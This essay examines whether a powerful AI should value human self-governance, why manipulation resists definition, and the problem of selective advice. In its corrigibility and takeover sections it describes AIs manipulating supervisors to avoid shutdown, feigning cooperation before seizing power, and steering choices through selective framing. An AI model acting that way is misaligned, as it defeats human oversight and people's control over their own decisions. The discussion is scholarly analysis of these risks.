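# Human self-governance as a value for AI systems, and the problem of defining manipulation

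## What it would mean for an AI to leave humans to run their own affairs

AI alignment is the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue what people actually want. Its researchers usually ask how to give good values to a superintelligent AI, a hypothetical system that outthinks humans at practically everything. The proposal that such an AI should value human self-governance is less ambitious. If the larger effort mostly fails, the AI could end up with odd views about beauty, what makes a life go well and what the galaxies are for. It might still value letting humans decide human affairs for themselves, and people would be glad of that.

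An AI that leaves humans to run their own affairs must do more than let them survive. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an online essay on human prospects alongside far more capable AIs, describes an AI that cares about humanity just enough not to let it die out. The essay compares this AI to people who discover a civilization of intelligent octopuses and would probably spare it if doing so required almost no sacrifice. The octopuses would survive and perhaps live well, but self-governance would also require them to have a say in how their civilization is run.

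Caring about freedom in some loose sense is not enough either. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares consider an AI with a slight preference for "free people getting what they want". They do not expect such an AI to come about, but they use it to show how many things the phrase could mean. The AI might grant every wish that any human makes, within a small energy budget, until somebody wishes for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might let them grow and change, but steer them into becoming something that suits the AI. Or it might copy human minds into a simulation and never intervene, and the first to master the environment would become permanent dictators over the rest.

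All four of these AIs leave people free in some respect, but people don't govern themselves under any of them. The wish-granter gives individuals power but removes any common decision about how to use it. Fixed values take away people's ability to change their minds. With a thumb on the scales, people still go through a decision process, but something else determines the result. The simulation differs from the other three because the AI interferes with nobody, and humans lose their self-governance to other humans.

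### What the AI would refrain from doing

In *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines this restraint more precisely by separating two fears that usually appear together. (Clippy is a stock figure in this literature, an AI that wants only to turn the universe into paperclips.) One fear is that AIs will kill people, steal their property and overthrow their governments. The other is that AIs will gain power in a way that lets their values, rather than human ones, shape the future. The first kind of conduct breaks boundaries that nearly every legal and moral tradition protects. Carlsmith finds that ordinary liberal norms offer much less guidance about the second, taken by itself.

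Carlsmith also has a useful name, "meddling preferences", for preferences about what others do within the space that is properly theirs. An AI that valued human self-governance could have any number of these. It would decline to act on them, or at least to act on them by taking over. Some cases:

- Carlsmith imagines a man who wakes up in a peaceful alien civilization that contains no suffering and spends all its resources on paperclips. The man would much prefer that it spent them on fun. Carlsmith thinks he should mostly leave the aliens alone, perhaps moving to another planet, and should not seize their government and convert their factories. Reverse the roles and the man is the AI, looking on while humans pour their resources into cathedrals and football.
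- Voters elect a government whose budget, by the AI's calculation, will cause a recession. The AI does not alter the count, freeze the treasury's accounts or threaten to.
- Someone decides to take up a legal but very dangerous activity. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), in which the company sets out the values it wants its Claude models to have, already covers this on a small scale: Claude may express concern, but should respect that the decision belongs to the person.

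If an AI that everyone trusts gave a journalist its election forecast, and the forecast was published the week before the vote, it might decide the result as surely as a tampered count. Yet nobody would call answering the journalist's question a coup. How much a policy of non-interference (leaving others' choices alone) forbids depends on what counts as interference.

### Persons and peoples

Autonomy is a person's capacity to form their own aims and make their own decisions by their own reasoning. Self-governance is the corresponding capacity of a group to decide its common affairs by its own procedures. The two can conflict, but they usually support each other, since a vote means little if the voters cannot think for themselves.

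Suppose a country's citizens vote, in a fair and well-informed referendum, to forbid a minority faith from holding services. An AI that stays out of it respects the people's decision but leaves the believers to the police. Shielding the believers would protect their autonomy, but it would also overrule the procedure through which the whole country governs itself. The principle of leaving humans to run their own affairs doesn't settle which the AI should do, because there are humans on both sides.

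Carlsmith meets the same difficulty. Parents may not abuse their children even in the privacy of their own home, and some human rights abuses inside a state justify crossing its borders. Carlsmith's explanation is that such interventions often prevent another boundary violation, within the boundary being crossed. This covers genocide, but it settles the referendum case only after somebody decides whether a ban on worship is such a violation or an ordinary law that a minority dislikes. Carlsmith admits that the ethics of boundaries is full of similar tangles, such as whether a society may tax its rich paperclip-makers to benefit its poor staple-makers. Anthropic lists autonomy and self-determination alongside political freedom, the rule of law and the protection of vulnerable groups, in no particular order, and asks Claude to weigh them. That may be enough for a chatbot, but an AI strong enough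 to enforce its answer on a country would need to know at what point an injury to some members defeats the group's claim to be left alone.

### Force can be specified fairly well

Philosophers commonly distinguish three ways of getting people to do things. Coercion uses force, or a threat too serious to reasonably resist. Rational persuasion offers reasons that people can assess for themselves. Manipulation is influence that is neither coercion nor legitimate persuasion and that people usually consider wrong. Philosophers disagree about how to define it more precisely.

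Of these, coercion is the easiest to write rules about. Maximilian Kiener's encyclopedia article *Coercion* divides it into a physical kind, which acts on the body (pushing someone to the floor, locking them up), and a volitional kind, which usually works by threats, as when a robber demands your money or your life. Scott Anderson's *Coercion as enforcement* contrasts two ways of defining coercion. One looks at the coercer's means, which are force, violence and similar powers, and threats that rest on them. The other looks at the pressure on the victim's will. Anderson prefers the first. It also suits rules for an AI, because an observer can check whether the AI killed or confined anyone, or seized property or threatened to. Two people with the same record of events would mostly agree on the answers.

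People would not always agree on what counts as a threat, because a threat proposes to make someone worse off than some baseline, and the baseline can be disputed. Kiener recounts the standard example, from the philosopher Robert Nozick. A slave owner who beats a slave every morning offers to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain task. This is a generous offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires. A powerful AI could easily create similar cases. Suppose it has run a country's electricity grid for twenty years and says it will stop unless parliament changes a law. People who now depend on the grid will hear a threat, while the AI might say it is withdrawing a favour. Theorists also dispute whether offers can coerce, and whether a police officer's legitimate "drop the gun or I will shoot" counts as coercion. But these disputes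 are about borderline cases, and a rule that covered only the undisputed ones would already forbid most of what people fear from a violent takeover.

### "Do not steer them" cannot yet be specified

Manipulation is hard to define even in typical cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised in March 2026) opens with an example in which Irving wants Tonya to do X, but she plans to do Y. Reasoning with her has failed, and he will not use force. He might make her feel guilty, nag her, exaggerate the advantages of X, dwell on something about Y that frightens her, sulk, or make her doubt her own judgment so that she relies on his. One could reasonably call any of these manipulation, but they have no outward feature in common. Irving only talks and behaves in ordinary ways, and the same words can be innocent in another setting. If Y is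 seriously immoral, for example, making Tonya feel guilty about it may not be manipulation.

If the rule forbade everything except rational persuasion, it would also forbid things hardly anyone objects to, such as showing graphic pictures of what smoking does to the lungs or dressing up for a job interview. If it permitted only accurate information, it would still allow steering, because the selection of facts can influence a choice. A nutrition label gives accurate figures, but its presence may lead a shopper to choose dinner more for health and less for taste. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear that 90% survive it than when they hear that 10% die, and a surgeon who gives both figures still has to give one first.

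Some defenders of "nudges", small and deliberate changes in how a choice is presented, conclude that choosing a frame on purpose cannot be manipulative, since some frame is unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. Jones is bound to bump into other passengers on a crowded subway car, but this does not entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door on the way to a job interview. Some influence is inevitable, but that does not excuse all of it, and there is no agreed test for which influence needs excusing. The AI with the election forecast has to choose a frame, as the surgeon does, but its choice could influence a whole electorate.

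Developers need a working definition in the meantime. Anthropic defines manipulation as an attempt to influence beliefs or actions through illegitimate means that bypass a person's rational agency. It counts evidence, demonstrations, sound arguments and accurate, relevant appeals to emotion as acceptable, but not bribery or techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. These examples help, but the definition depends on the word "illegitimate", which itself needs defining. Anthropic also points to a problem of scale that Irving never had. Claude talks with so many people at once that nudging them towards its own views could have an outsized effect on what a society thinks, even if each nudge is too slight to matter in a single conversation. An AI might therefore weaken a people's self-governance without doing much to any one person's autonomy.

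### Two questions about manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two questions about manipulation. The identification question is which influences are manipulative. Some philosophers define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, others as trickery, as pressure, or by the manipulator's state of mind, and still others deny that any definition will work. The evaluation question is when manipulation is wrong, and why.

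Deciding what counts as manipulation does not settle when it is wrong. Suppose Irving, an interrogator, plays on the emotions of Tonya, a captured terrorist, to learn where in the city she has hidden a bomb. This seems to be manipulation, and it also seems justified. But the answers to the two questions do constrain each other. Anyone who defines manipulation as all influence other than coercion and rational persuasion, and then holds that it is always wrong, has to condemn every appeal that is not an argument, which few people would accept.

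Most philosophers therefore stop short of an absolute ban. Some consider manipulation wrong *pro tanto*, meaning that it always counts against an action but other considerations can outweigh it. Irving should still get the location honestly if he can. Others consider it wrong only *prima facie*, meaning that there is a presumption against it which some situations cancel altogether, as with a feint in football. An AI's designers would have to choose among these positions. The choice matters more for an AI than for Irving, because a system that foresees far more disasters than any interrogator would also find far more occasions when the stakes seem to outweigh the wrong.

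Harm cannot fully explain why manipulation is wrong. Suppose Tonya has left an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into staying away. He has done her good, but many would still say that helping her honestly would have been better. A benevolent AI that manipulated people for their own good would be in the same position as Irving, and if manipulation were wrong only because of harm, there would be nothing to object to. On other accounts, manipulation is wrong because it damages a person's autonomy, or because it treats a person as a device to operate. Each of these accounts has critics. Sarah Buss argues that manipulated people still make their own choices, so the wrongness of manipulation has little to do with autonomy. Sophie Gibert holds that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some independent right.

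Everything Irving does is everyday manipulation. Writers on free will use the word for something much more drastic, the reprogramming of all or most of a person's mental states by neural engineering, supernatural intervention or thorough brainwashing. Most people think a victim of this has lost free will, and some philosophers argue that anyone in a deterministic universe is in a similar position. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few people have explored how the two kinds of manipulation are related. This gap becomes a problem with superintelligence, because an AI steering human development could replace what a civilization wants over some generations without suddenly reprogramming anyone, through many small influences that are each no worse than nagging or a well-chosen headline.

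### Corrigibility

Much of the debate about manipulation by AI took place in discussions of corrigibility. A corrigible AI lets the people responsible for it correct, change or stop it without resisting or manipulating them. Soares and colleagues defined a corrigible agent as one that cooperates with shutdown and with changes to its goals even though it has incentives to resist, as summarised in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026). It has these incentives because it will usually achieve less of its original goals if someone switches it off or changes them.

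An AI can resist human control by manipulating people as well as by physically stopping them. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, gives an example in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026). An AI that does not want its supervisor to shut it down can disable the shutdown button, or it can talk the supervisor out of wanting to press it. Both defeat the purpose of the button, but only disabling it leaves physical evidence. Training an AI to seek human approval may not help. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes worries that an AI that wants approval now will flatter people, and that one that wants their approval eventually will brainwash them.

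Corrigibility and respect for self-governance are different values, since a perfectly corrigible AI could serve a dictator, and an AI that left humanity entirely to itself might still refuse to let anyone switch it off. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the willingness to accept correction as a much more important part of the problem than aiming an AI at what people want, and as hard to maintain while the AI's capabilities grow. Both values need a definition, still missing, of the difference between manipulating people and giving them counsel, meaning helpful and legitimate influence on their beliefs and aims. It is an open question whether anyone can state that difference exactly enough to build it into a machine.

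## The case for making self-governance what the AI values

Utilitarianism, in its simplest form, holds that an agent should bring about as much welfare as possible. Carlsmith compares it to Clippy because both rank whole worlds by how much of a favoured thing they contain, and both could get more of that thing by putting the atoms in human bodies to another use. For a utilitarian, that use would be "hedonium", a hypothetical material that produces as much pleasure as physics allows. A utilitarian with unlimited power would therefore have a reason, at least in theory, to kill everyone. Maximising something nobler, such as beauty or friendship, doesn't avoid the problem, because people are very unlikely to be the most efficient use of their own atoms for producing those either.

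An AI could thus have excellent taste and still get rid of humanity to make room for something better. Carlsmith argues that most people don't behave like this because they hold a different kind of value, which he calls niceness. Being nice means giving other agents' preferences some weight in their own right. If a planet of aliens does not want to die, that counts against killing them, whatever one thinks of how they spend their time. Niceness also involves helping others on their own terms when this requires little sacrifice, and not enslaving or oppressing them. It is less demanding than preference utilitarianism, the view that an agent should only satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible. Carlsmith rejects that view, partly because it would require satisfying sadists' preferences too.

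Liberal norms turn niceness into rules that strangers can live by. Carlsmith imagines a sect, founded in the 1960s, whose kind and scrupulously law-abiding members spend their money on paperclips and fill their garages with boxes of them. One neighbour collects stamps and another listens to noise music. A liberal leaves the sect alone if it breaks no laws and hurts no one. The neighbours can disagree about what is worth making as long as they respect certain boundaries, deal with each other on terms that both sides accept, and leave each other some room.

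Carlsmith is mainly concerned with how humans should treat AIs whose values differ from theirs, but choosing an AI's values raises the reverse question of how it should treat humans. He thinks people should try to be the sort of agents that aliens would not fear creating, which links the two questions, because humans are now in the aliens' position. They may not manage to build an AI that shares their tastes, but one that treated them as the liberal treats the paperclip sect would be much less frightening.

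It might still disappoint them. In a second version of the story, the sect lawfully becomes more powerful than all other groups combined. Everyone else keeps a secure and ample backyard, while most of the galaxies become paperclips. Carlsmith would consider this a catastrophic waste, even though the sect crossed nobody's boundaries. He also stipulates that the sect influences politics and public opinion by above-board methods. Most readers can picture what that means for a human sect, but when he stipulates it for an AI that persuades far better than any human, he assumes an answer to what counts as manipulation.

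### An AI that need not know what is good

Another reason to let people govern themselves is that the AI, or whoever programmed it, may be wrong about what is good for them. Yudkowsky (2004) built the design in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* around this worry. The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and had grown up further together, and would act where those wishes agreed. Several modest motives behind this extremely ambitious design support self-governance whether or not the design would work.

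Yudkowsky lists several aims, including to avoid hijacking humanity's destiny and to keep humankind ultimately in charge of it. He says the people who happen to program the first superintelligence are ordinary and deserve no larger vote than anyone else. He tests this by imagining that al-Qaeda's programmers are building the AI and sincerely want to avoid ruining the future. Telling them to adopt his values would be useless, but he could sensibly tell them to distrust their present opinions and consult all of humanity. They would give him the same advice, so he thinks he should follow it.

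Yudkowsky would not even write a bill of rights into the AI, because if he set down ten rights he would expect to get at least three wrong. A libertarian questioner worried that a majority might then coerce the rest, and said that libertarianism imposes nothing on anybody. Yudkowsky replied that choosing libertarianism on humanity's behalf would itself be an imposition. He also argued that people who start from a collective arrangement can later adopt an individualist one, while an individualist arrangement gives them no way to revise the rules for everyone. His position is consistent, but it guarantees a minority faith no protection if a referendum bans it. Yudkowsky guessed that humanity would choose a bill of rights at the first opportunity, but admitted that nothing in his design ensured it.

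The modest AI also leaves room for moral change. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the year 2000. Many would be horrified that federal law had overruled the states on slavery, and even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage. An AI that enforced the best moral opinion of 1800 would have prevented changes that nearly everyone now regards as improvements. Yudkowsky suspects that people today also tolerate something their descendants will consider a crime. An AI that values self-governance doesn't have to know what that crime is, as long as it doesn't stop people from discovering it.

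In the comments on Carlsmith's essay, Wei Dai, a writer on AI and philosophy, gives some evidence for trusting the slow route. He observes that individuals and small groups who try to solve morality alone tend to become wildly overconfident or get stuck. Humanity as a whole is arguably the only group with a record of sustained philosophical progress. He adds that people can always hand over power later, once they are sure it is right, whereas handing it over too early could be a moral catastrophe. Carlsmith answers that the same reasoning would let a few programmers seize all power now and promise to share it after they had thought the matter through. An AI could also use it to justify taking control to keep humanity's options open. But Carlsmith points out in his essay that someone who takes over the world to learn whether they should have done so may already have done wrong.

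Yudkowsky's design falls short of self-governance, at least at first, because it acts on a forecast of what people would want, and that forecast can override what they decide today. He expected the AI to hand over gradually to direct voting as people became wise enough for their decisions to match their deeper wishes. Between human beings he favours a stricter rule. If his imaginary friend Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, Fred's decision should stand, because humans are too unreliable at guessing what others really want and too fond of interfering. Yudkowsky thinks different precautions apply to a superintelligence. Someone who wants the AI to value self-governance would apply this rule to the AI as well, and accept that Fred will sometimes choose the wrong box even after hearing which one holds the diamond.

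The losses could be much larger than a diamond. Carlsmith concedes that a future society could respect property, pass its laws democratically and obey them, and still lose love, joy and even consciousness. Preventing this takes agents who care about those things and have enough power to preserve them. If the AI is not to be one of these agents, humans must be, and the case for self-governance rests partly on the hope that humans will preserve what matters.

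### Why people would want to steer for themselves

Even an AI that knew exactly what was good for people would have a reason to hold back. Yudkowsky explains it in *Free to Optimize* (2009), starting with the law. The standard rationale for following precedent, even when later judges know more, is that people can sign contracts and make plans only if they can predict what the courts will do. On this view, judges provide a stable setting in which people can improve their own lives, rather than trying to make the world perfect.

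Strong help can spoil this in two ways. It may be so thorough that the result no longer depends on what the person does, or the person may rely on it so much that they stop trying. Something like the second already happens to some children with a hundred million dollars in a trust fund. The first is rarer because human helpers cannot predict or control enough to make the person's own actions irrelevant, but a superintelligence might be able to.

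In Yudkowsky's example, an AI wants you to have at least $1,000,000. It foresees that you will earn $999,750 if left alone, so it gives you $250 and leaves. You earned 99.975% of the money, but your effort made no difference to whether you reached $1,000,000, because the AI would have given you the whole amount if it had foreseen you doing nothing. A second AI gives you $1,000,000 whatever you do, and you earn $999,750 on top. It has given you four thousand times as much as the first AI, yet Yudkowsky thinks it has interfered less with your life, because every dollar you earned made you a dollar richer.

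Yudkowsky accepts the odd consequence that if two AIs each gave you $250, one might be steering you and the other not, because they arrived at the figure in different ways. A commenter on the essay suggested checking instead what the AI would have done if you had worked more or less hard. This is easier than testing the AI's reasoning, at least where someone can run the AI on different cases. The AI also couldn't solve the problem by hiding its help, because Yudkowsky says people want to steer their own lives and wouldn't be satisfied with merely believing that they do.

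Yudkowsky's tentative solution is better background rules. People pray to gods, or to anything that resembles one, but nobody prays to gravity to spare their aeroplane. Gravity makes no exceptions, so people learn how it works and build accordingly. A superintelligence could improve a few such rules and otherwise stay out of the way. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* already contains an example. Everyone now ages, weakens and dies, and an AI could change that rule and let people decide what to do with the extra time. *31 Laws of Fun*, a summary of his essays on what would make a future worth living in, says the rules should be the same for everyone. If the initial rules were chosen well, the AI would not need to constantly adjust individual lives.

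The idea works better for ageing than for much else that people would want. Another commenter pointed out that the improvements people care about involve complicated human concepts, and that rules about those may need an intelligence to apply them. A rule against killing people, for example, would have to distinguish murder from surgery that goes wrong. People might then be ruled by a mind again, one they understood less well than a human ruler. Someone also has to choose the rules, and if the AI does so alone, it will have settled the most important political question humans ever faced, however little it interferes afterwards.

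### "Free people getting what they want"

A modest goal requires the AI to know less about what is good, but its designers still have to specify whom it should leave alone and what leaving them alone involves. Yudkowsky and Soares think most ways of specifying "free people getting what they want" turn out badly. They describe three more of these on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, besides the wish-granter, the fixed values, the thumb on the scales and the simulation.

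- The AI separates people so that they cannot kill each other, then grants each of them wishes within an energy budget. All but the most cautious and thoughtful ruin their minds or their lives.
- It builds a small habitable world and satisfies every preference that people appear to have, including those for spite and vengeance, which they might have outgrown.
- It counts all life forms almost equally as people and builds a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.

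A defender of self-governance can answer the first two, because both AIs respond to what individuals want and ignore what people decide together. Someone who longs for revenge may also vote for courts that forbid it, and an AI that respected self-governance would leave those courts in place. The nematodes are harder to dismiss, because a rule that excluded them for having no common decisions to respect might also exclude infants. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay, tailcalled, raises a related problem. If even very simple minds have boundaries that the AI must respect, somebody could mass-produce such minds and claim protection for them all.

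An AI that biases how humanity changes is the hardest case for someone defending self-governance as a value for AI. People would still argue and vote, so pointing to those procedures does not help the defender. To rule this AI out, its designers would have to say how biasing a change differs from contributing to it, which requires the missing distinction between manipulation and counsel.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI that valued human freedom would have other preferences too. Humans who want to preserve nature would probably still edit out the mosquitoes that kill children and the parasites that eat their hosts alive, because they also care about suffering. Likewise, an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably have some edits in mind. If it liked order, for instance, it might respect every human decision while making humans slightly more orderly.

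Yet Yudkowsky and Soares give a partial reply on the same page. An AI could aim at whatever humans are trying to do, or would be trying to do if they were wiser, so nobody would have to list and weigh every human preference. Humanity might one day learn to build such an AI. They do not think anyone can do it by growing giant AIs that nobody understands, and they doubt that a fledgling AI's regard for human freedom would survive once it began to modify itself. Their argument is strong against expecting an AI to value human self-governance by luck, but much weaker against deliberately choosing that value as a target, since they accept that skilled enough designers could build an AI with this kind of goal.

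### Whether respect for norms holds out against other goals

Byrnes doubts that the value would last even if the designers got it right. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, he considers an AI with two motives loosely based on human ones. The first is a desire for people to feel more pleasure and less displeasure, which on its own could end with everyone strapped to a table on a heroin drip. The second makes the AI respect people's preferences and take pride in following social norms. Byrnes worries that the first would eventually prevail, since the AI could follow the norms while they drifted towards what it wanted. He isn't sure, though, and says it might turn out fine.

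Byrnes was more encouraging about one part of the question in a 2024 comment on Carlsmith's essay. Some alignment researchers believe that any AI able to invent technology and improve itself must care only about outcomes. Byrnes rejects this, because humans invent things and also care about following norms. But he thinks an AI that also cares about norms may be at a disadvantage against one that cares only about the distant future. The latter can behave well whenever a good reputation is useful and seize power whenever it can get away with it. Other things being equal, the distant future will look more like what that AI wants. So it may not be enough for one AI to value self-governance if people also build rivals that do not.

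Designers could try to protect the value by giving the AI no strong goals about outcomes, but Byrnes thinks it needs some to do the difficult work he wants from it. They could instead make respect for boundaries its strongest goal. Tailcalled warns that an AI set on preventing boundary violations would encourage people to call whatever they wanted a boundary in order to get its help. If designers treat boundaries only as prohibitions, the AI will look for the nearest route that nobody thought to forbid. They would need a value firm enough to restrain the AI's other goals without becoming another thing for it to maximise, and none of these writers explains how to build one.

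### Boundaries that one side can cross at no cost

Carlsmith asks what keeps one agent from violating another's boundaries. In Yudkowsky's picture of the future, only hard power and ethics do this, and the AIs have all of the hard power and no ethics. Among humans, power and ethics usually work together. People with roughly comparable power avoid large losses by not fighting, and tolerant societies attract talent, as when German scientists worked on the Manhattan Project rather than for the Nazis. A superintelligence facing humans who cannot hurt it would gain much less from restraint.

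Byrnes lists further reasons to think that cooperation might stop being advantageous. Tiny machines that ignore boundaries may be easier to build than defences against them. A human who wants allies has to win people over, but an AI can run more copies of itself, perhaps on chips it has taken from its rivals. Few humans can act sincerely cooperative for years and then betray their allies as soon as it benefits them, but future AIs might be better at it. Carl Shulman, replying to Byrnes, suggests that two AIs could still trust each other by jointly building a third to carry out their agreement and gradually handing their resources over to it. This might keep the peace between AIs, but humans could join such a deal only if they could check what the third AI was built to do.

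Carlsmith has two replies. One is that AIs may not go straight from being weak to being dominant. If humans and AIs have comparable power for a time, liberal arrangements could still benefit both, and people could use that time to offer AIs a future they would have reason to help bring about. This is plausible, but it only applies until AIs become much more powerful than humans.

His other reply is that ethics alone can sometimes hold a boundary. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, makes a similar point in a comment on Soares's essay *Cosmopolitan values don’t come free*, where he observes that humans care at least a little about the preferences of the agents they deal with, even powerless ones. Christiano still puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%. His observation shows that restraint towards the powerless is possible, but most people who care a little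 about cows still eat them. Yudkowsky thinks that such niceness is peculiar to humans, or at least to evolved creatures, and that AIs will not have it by default.

If he is right, somebody has to deliberately give the AI this value, and that is the best argument for making human self-governance something the AI values for its own sake. A bargain would protect people only while they had something to bargain with. But if people relied on the AI's values instead, they would depend on its ethics for everything, and on some accounts that means they would not be free however kindly it treated them. They would also have to judge those ethics in advance. Seth Herd, another commenter on Carlsmith's essay, asks how anyone could tell whether an AI that seemed tolerant was only pretending until it gained power, or would sincerely change its mind afterward.

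## Why a powerful AI cannot avoid influencing people

Even if people could check that an AI sincerely wanted to leave them in charge, they would still ask it for help, and its help would still affect what they decided. In *The limits of corrigibility*, Stuart Armstrong (2018) imagines the AI as valet to an ageing billionaire who is writing a will and has to divide his money among his grandnephews. The billionaire asks the valet for the family photo albums to look through while he decides.

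The billionaire won't have time to look through every album. A valet who favoured one grandnephew could put the best pictures of him on top, all of them genuine. Armstrong calls this clearly manipulative. He suggests that the valet instead pick a representative cross-section of the photos or, better still, first ask what the billionaire wants to judge by and pick photos that are both representative and relevant to that.

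### Where a representative sample stops working

Asking for the criteria helps only if the billionaire knows what they are. In Armstrong's next version, the billionaire says he cares only about whether his grandnephews were kind and considerate, but the valet knows that he also values flattery. He would admit this if gently coaxed. If the valet chooses photos for kindness alone, he leaves out something that matters to his employer. If he includes evidence of flattery anyway, he ignores what his employer told him. If he coaxes the billionaire, he influences the decision before choosing any photos. The problem is worse if only a manipulative conversation would bring out the admission.

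Or the billionaire is going senile and wants to decide as he would have in his prime. He underestimates how much his mind has declined, and he misremembers what he was like back then. The valet could choose photos for the man as he is now, as he used to be, or as he believes he used to be, and these might be quite different photos.

In the hardest version, the billionaire wants to leave his money to a good charity, has only vague ideas about what "good" means, and asks the valet to teach him. The valet might dwell on administrative costs, tell a heart-rending story, or introduce him to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where a donation does the most good. He might emphasize or downplay causes close to home. Each of these approaches fits something the billionaire already half believes. Presenting a representative sample of considerations would require a list of the relevant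 ones and some idea of how much each matters, which is what the billionaire asked the valet to supply. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that people partly construct their preferences through dealing with an AI, so the AI cannot simply find out what those preferences are and comply.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, suggested in a reply to Armstrong that the valet could describe all the ways he might persuade the billionaire and ask which one the billionaire would endorse. This is a sensible improvement, but the valet would still have to choose the order and wording of the options, which could influence the answer. Wei Dai also worried, in the same discussion, that a person may have little idea how they want their values to change, in which case the AI's own tendencies will largely determine how they do.

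### Ten true considerations

An example with invented numbers shows how much an adviser can influence a choice by selecting which true considerations to mention. Someone is choosing between A and B, and ten true considerations bear on the choice, five favoring each option. Each one shifts the log-odds of choosing A by 0.5, up or down. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of choosing A divided by the chance of choosing B. The person starts with a 50% chance of choosing A, which is a log-odds of 0, and has time to hear four considerations from the adviser.

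If all four favour A, the log-odds rise to 2. The odds are then e², or about 7.4 to 1, which is a chance of 88%. If all four favour B, the chance falls to 12%. There are 210 ways to choose four considerations out of ten:

| Considerations for A and for B | Log-odds of choosing A | Chance of choosing A | Number of such selections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | +2 | 88% | 5 |
| 3 and 1 | +1 | 73% | 50 |
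| 2 and 2 | 0 | 50% | 100 |
| 1 and 3 | −1 | 27% | 50 |
| 0 and 4 | −2 | 12% | 5 |

If the considerations are equally weighty, choosing two on each side seems honest, because it leaves the person at 50%, as hearing all ten would. Suppose one of those for A shifts the log-odds by 1.5 instead. Hearing all ten would then bring the person to 73%. A selection of two on each side would also give 73% if it included the weighty consideration, but 50% if it didn't. To tell which of these selections is more faithful, the adviser has to know how much that consideration should matter to this person, and in the charity case nobody has settled that yet.

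Selecting considerations at random doesn't help much either. If an adviser draws four of ten equal considerations at random, the chance that the person stays at 50% is less than half. And if the adviser can predict the effect of each draw, it has to decide whether to keep a lopsided one.

The extremes of 12% and 88% apply only if the person takes the adviser's selection of reasons at face value. Someone who knew that the adviser was selling A would expect four reasons for A whatever the truth was, and would discount them. So the danger is greatest with an adviser people trust. The selective adviser is a useful test for any definition of manipulation because it never lies or threatens, and the person can assess every reason it gives. A rule that required only accuracy would let it move the same person to either 12% or 88%.

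Real chatbots already raise a milder form of the problem. *AI 챗봇 선거 정보, 틀린 답보다 빠진 답이 문제다* (Lee, 2026), a Korean-language article on chatbots and election information, reports a 2026 check by the nonprofit States United. The check found no factual errors in the election answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI, but ChatGPT left out the list of candidates in 88.9% of the questions about candidates for governor. The omission may be unintended and may not favour anyone in particular, but a voter who has heard of only one candidate will probably not learn of the others. It is also easy to make an AI select information deliberately. In an experiment in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an AI promoted a preassigned ranking, partly through selective comparison and its framing of the criteria.

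### Saying nothing

Refusing to help also influences the decision, even if a cautious AI might prefer to stay out of it. If the valet refuses to fetch the albums, the billionaire will write his will from memory, and perhaps give most of the money to whichever grandnephew visited last. Refusing would be merely unhelpful if the valet didn't know this, but a valet who knew would be choosing between that will and the one the billionaire would write after seeing the photos.

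The same thing can happen to the person choosing between A and B. Suppose her brother-in-law will call tonight with three reasons for A and one for B. If the adviser says nothing, she will end up at 73%. If it uses her limited time to give her two reasons on each side, she will stay at 50%. The adviser can foresee both results, so it cannot avoid choosing between them.

If nobody relies on the adviser, its silence leaves her where she would have been had it never existed, which is a reason to treat silence as special. That reason is weaker once she has stopped reading the newspaper because the adviser usually tells her what she needs to know. If the adviser then stays silent, her brother-in-law has more influence than he would have had without the adviser.

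*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that even taking no political position implicitly favours the stronger side. This seems too strong as a general rule, since a referee who lets play continue doesn't unfairly favour the better team. But refusing to answer can hurt someone, for example when members of a minority ask about their legal rights and the AI declines because the subject is political.

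There is also no obviously neutral way to answer. Fisher and colleagues consider a question about how much of the budget should go to schools. An AI could state only that the current share is 30%, but some people would take this as an endorsement. It could instead present every reasonable view, but people disagree about which views are reasonable, and giving them all equal space can make a weak one look as credible as a strong one. The answer may also become too long for the person with time for only four considerations. Fisher and colleagues conclude that developers should aim to approximate neutrality, since it comes in degrees. That is reasonable advice for a chatbot, and some answers are clearly more even-handed than others, but the AI still has to decide which departures from neutrality matter least.

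### The argument from nudges

Philosophers have discussed much of this in the debate about nudges. Defenders of nudges point out that some influence is unavoidable. A cafeteria manager, for instance, has to put some food at eye level, and may as well choose the salads.

Douglas's *The Mere Substitution Defence of Nudging Works for Neurointerventions Too* examines a careful version of this argument. On this version, an intervention wrongs nobody if it exerts only kinds of influence that would have been present without it, and the nudge only substitutes one arrangement of the shelf for another. Douglas imagines that the staff instead spray a safe drug into the air that gives customers a mild desire for the flavours of vegetables. Most people would object to this much more than to the salads. Yet the chemistry of people's brains, bodies and surroundings always affects what they want to eat,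 so the spray, too, only substitutes one set of chemical influences for another. Douglas argues that anyone who defends the nudge this way has trouble rejecting the spray.

The same reasoning would excuse almost anything an AI did to people's values, because something is always changing them. In the discussion of Armstrong's valet, Paul Christiano suggested that compulsory schooling, new kinds of work, weaker family ties and declining religion may have changed people's values, in ways they never endorsed, more than AI will. He may be right, and his point is a fair warning against comparing AI with a world where everybody's values are entirely their own, but those changes don't justify adding to them on purpose.

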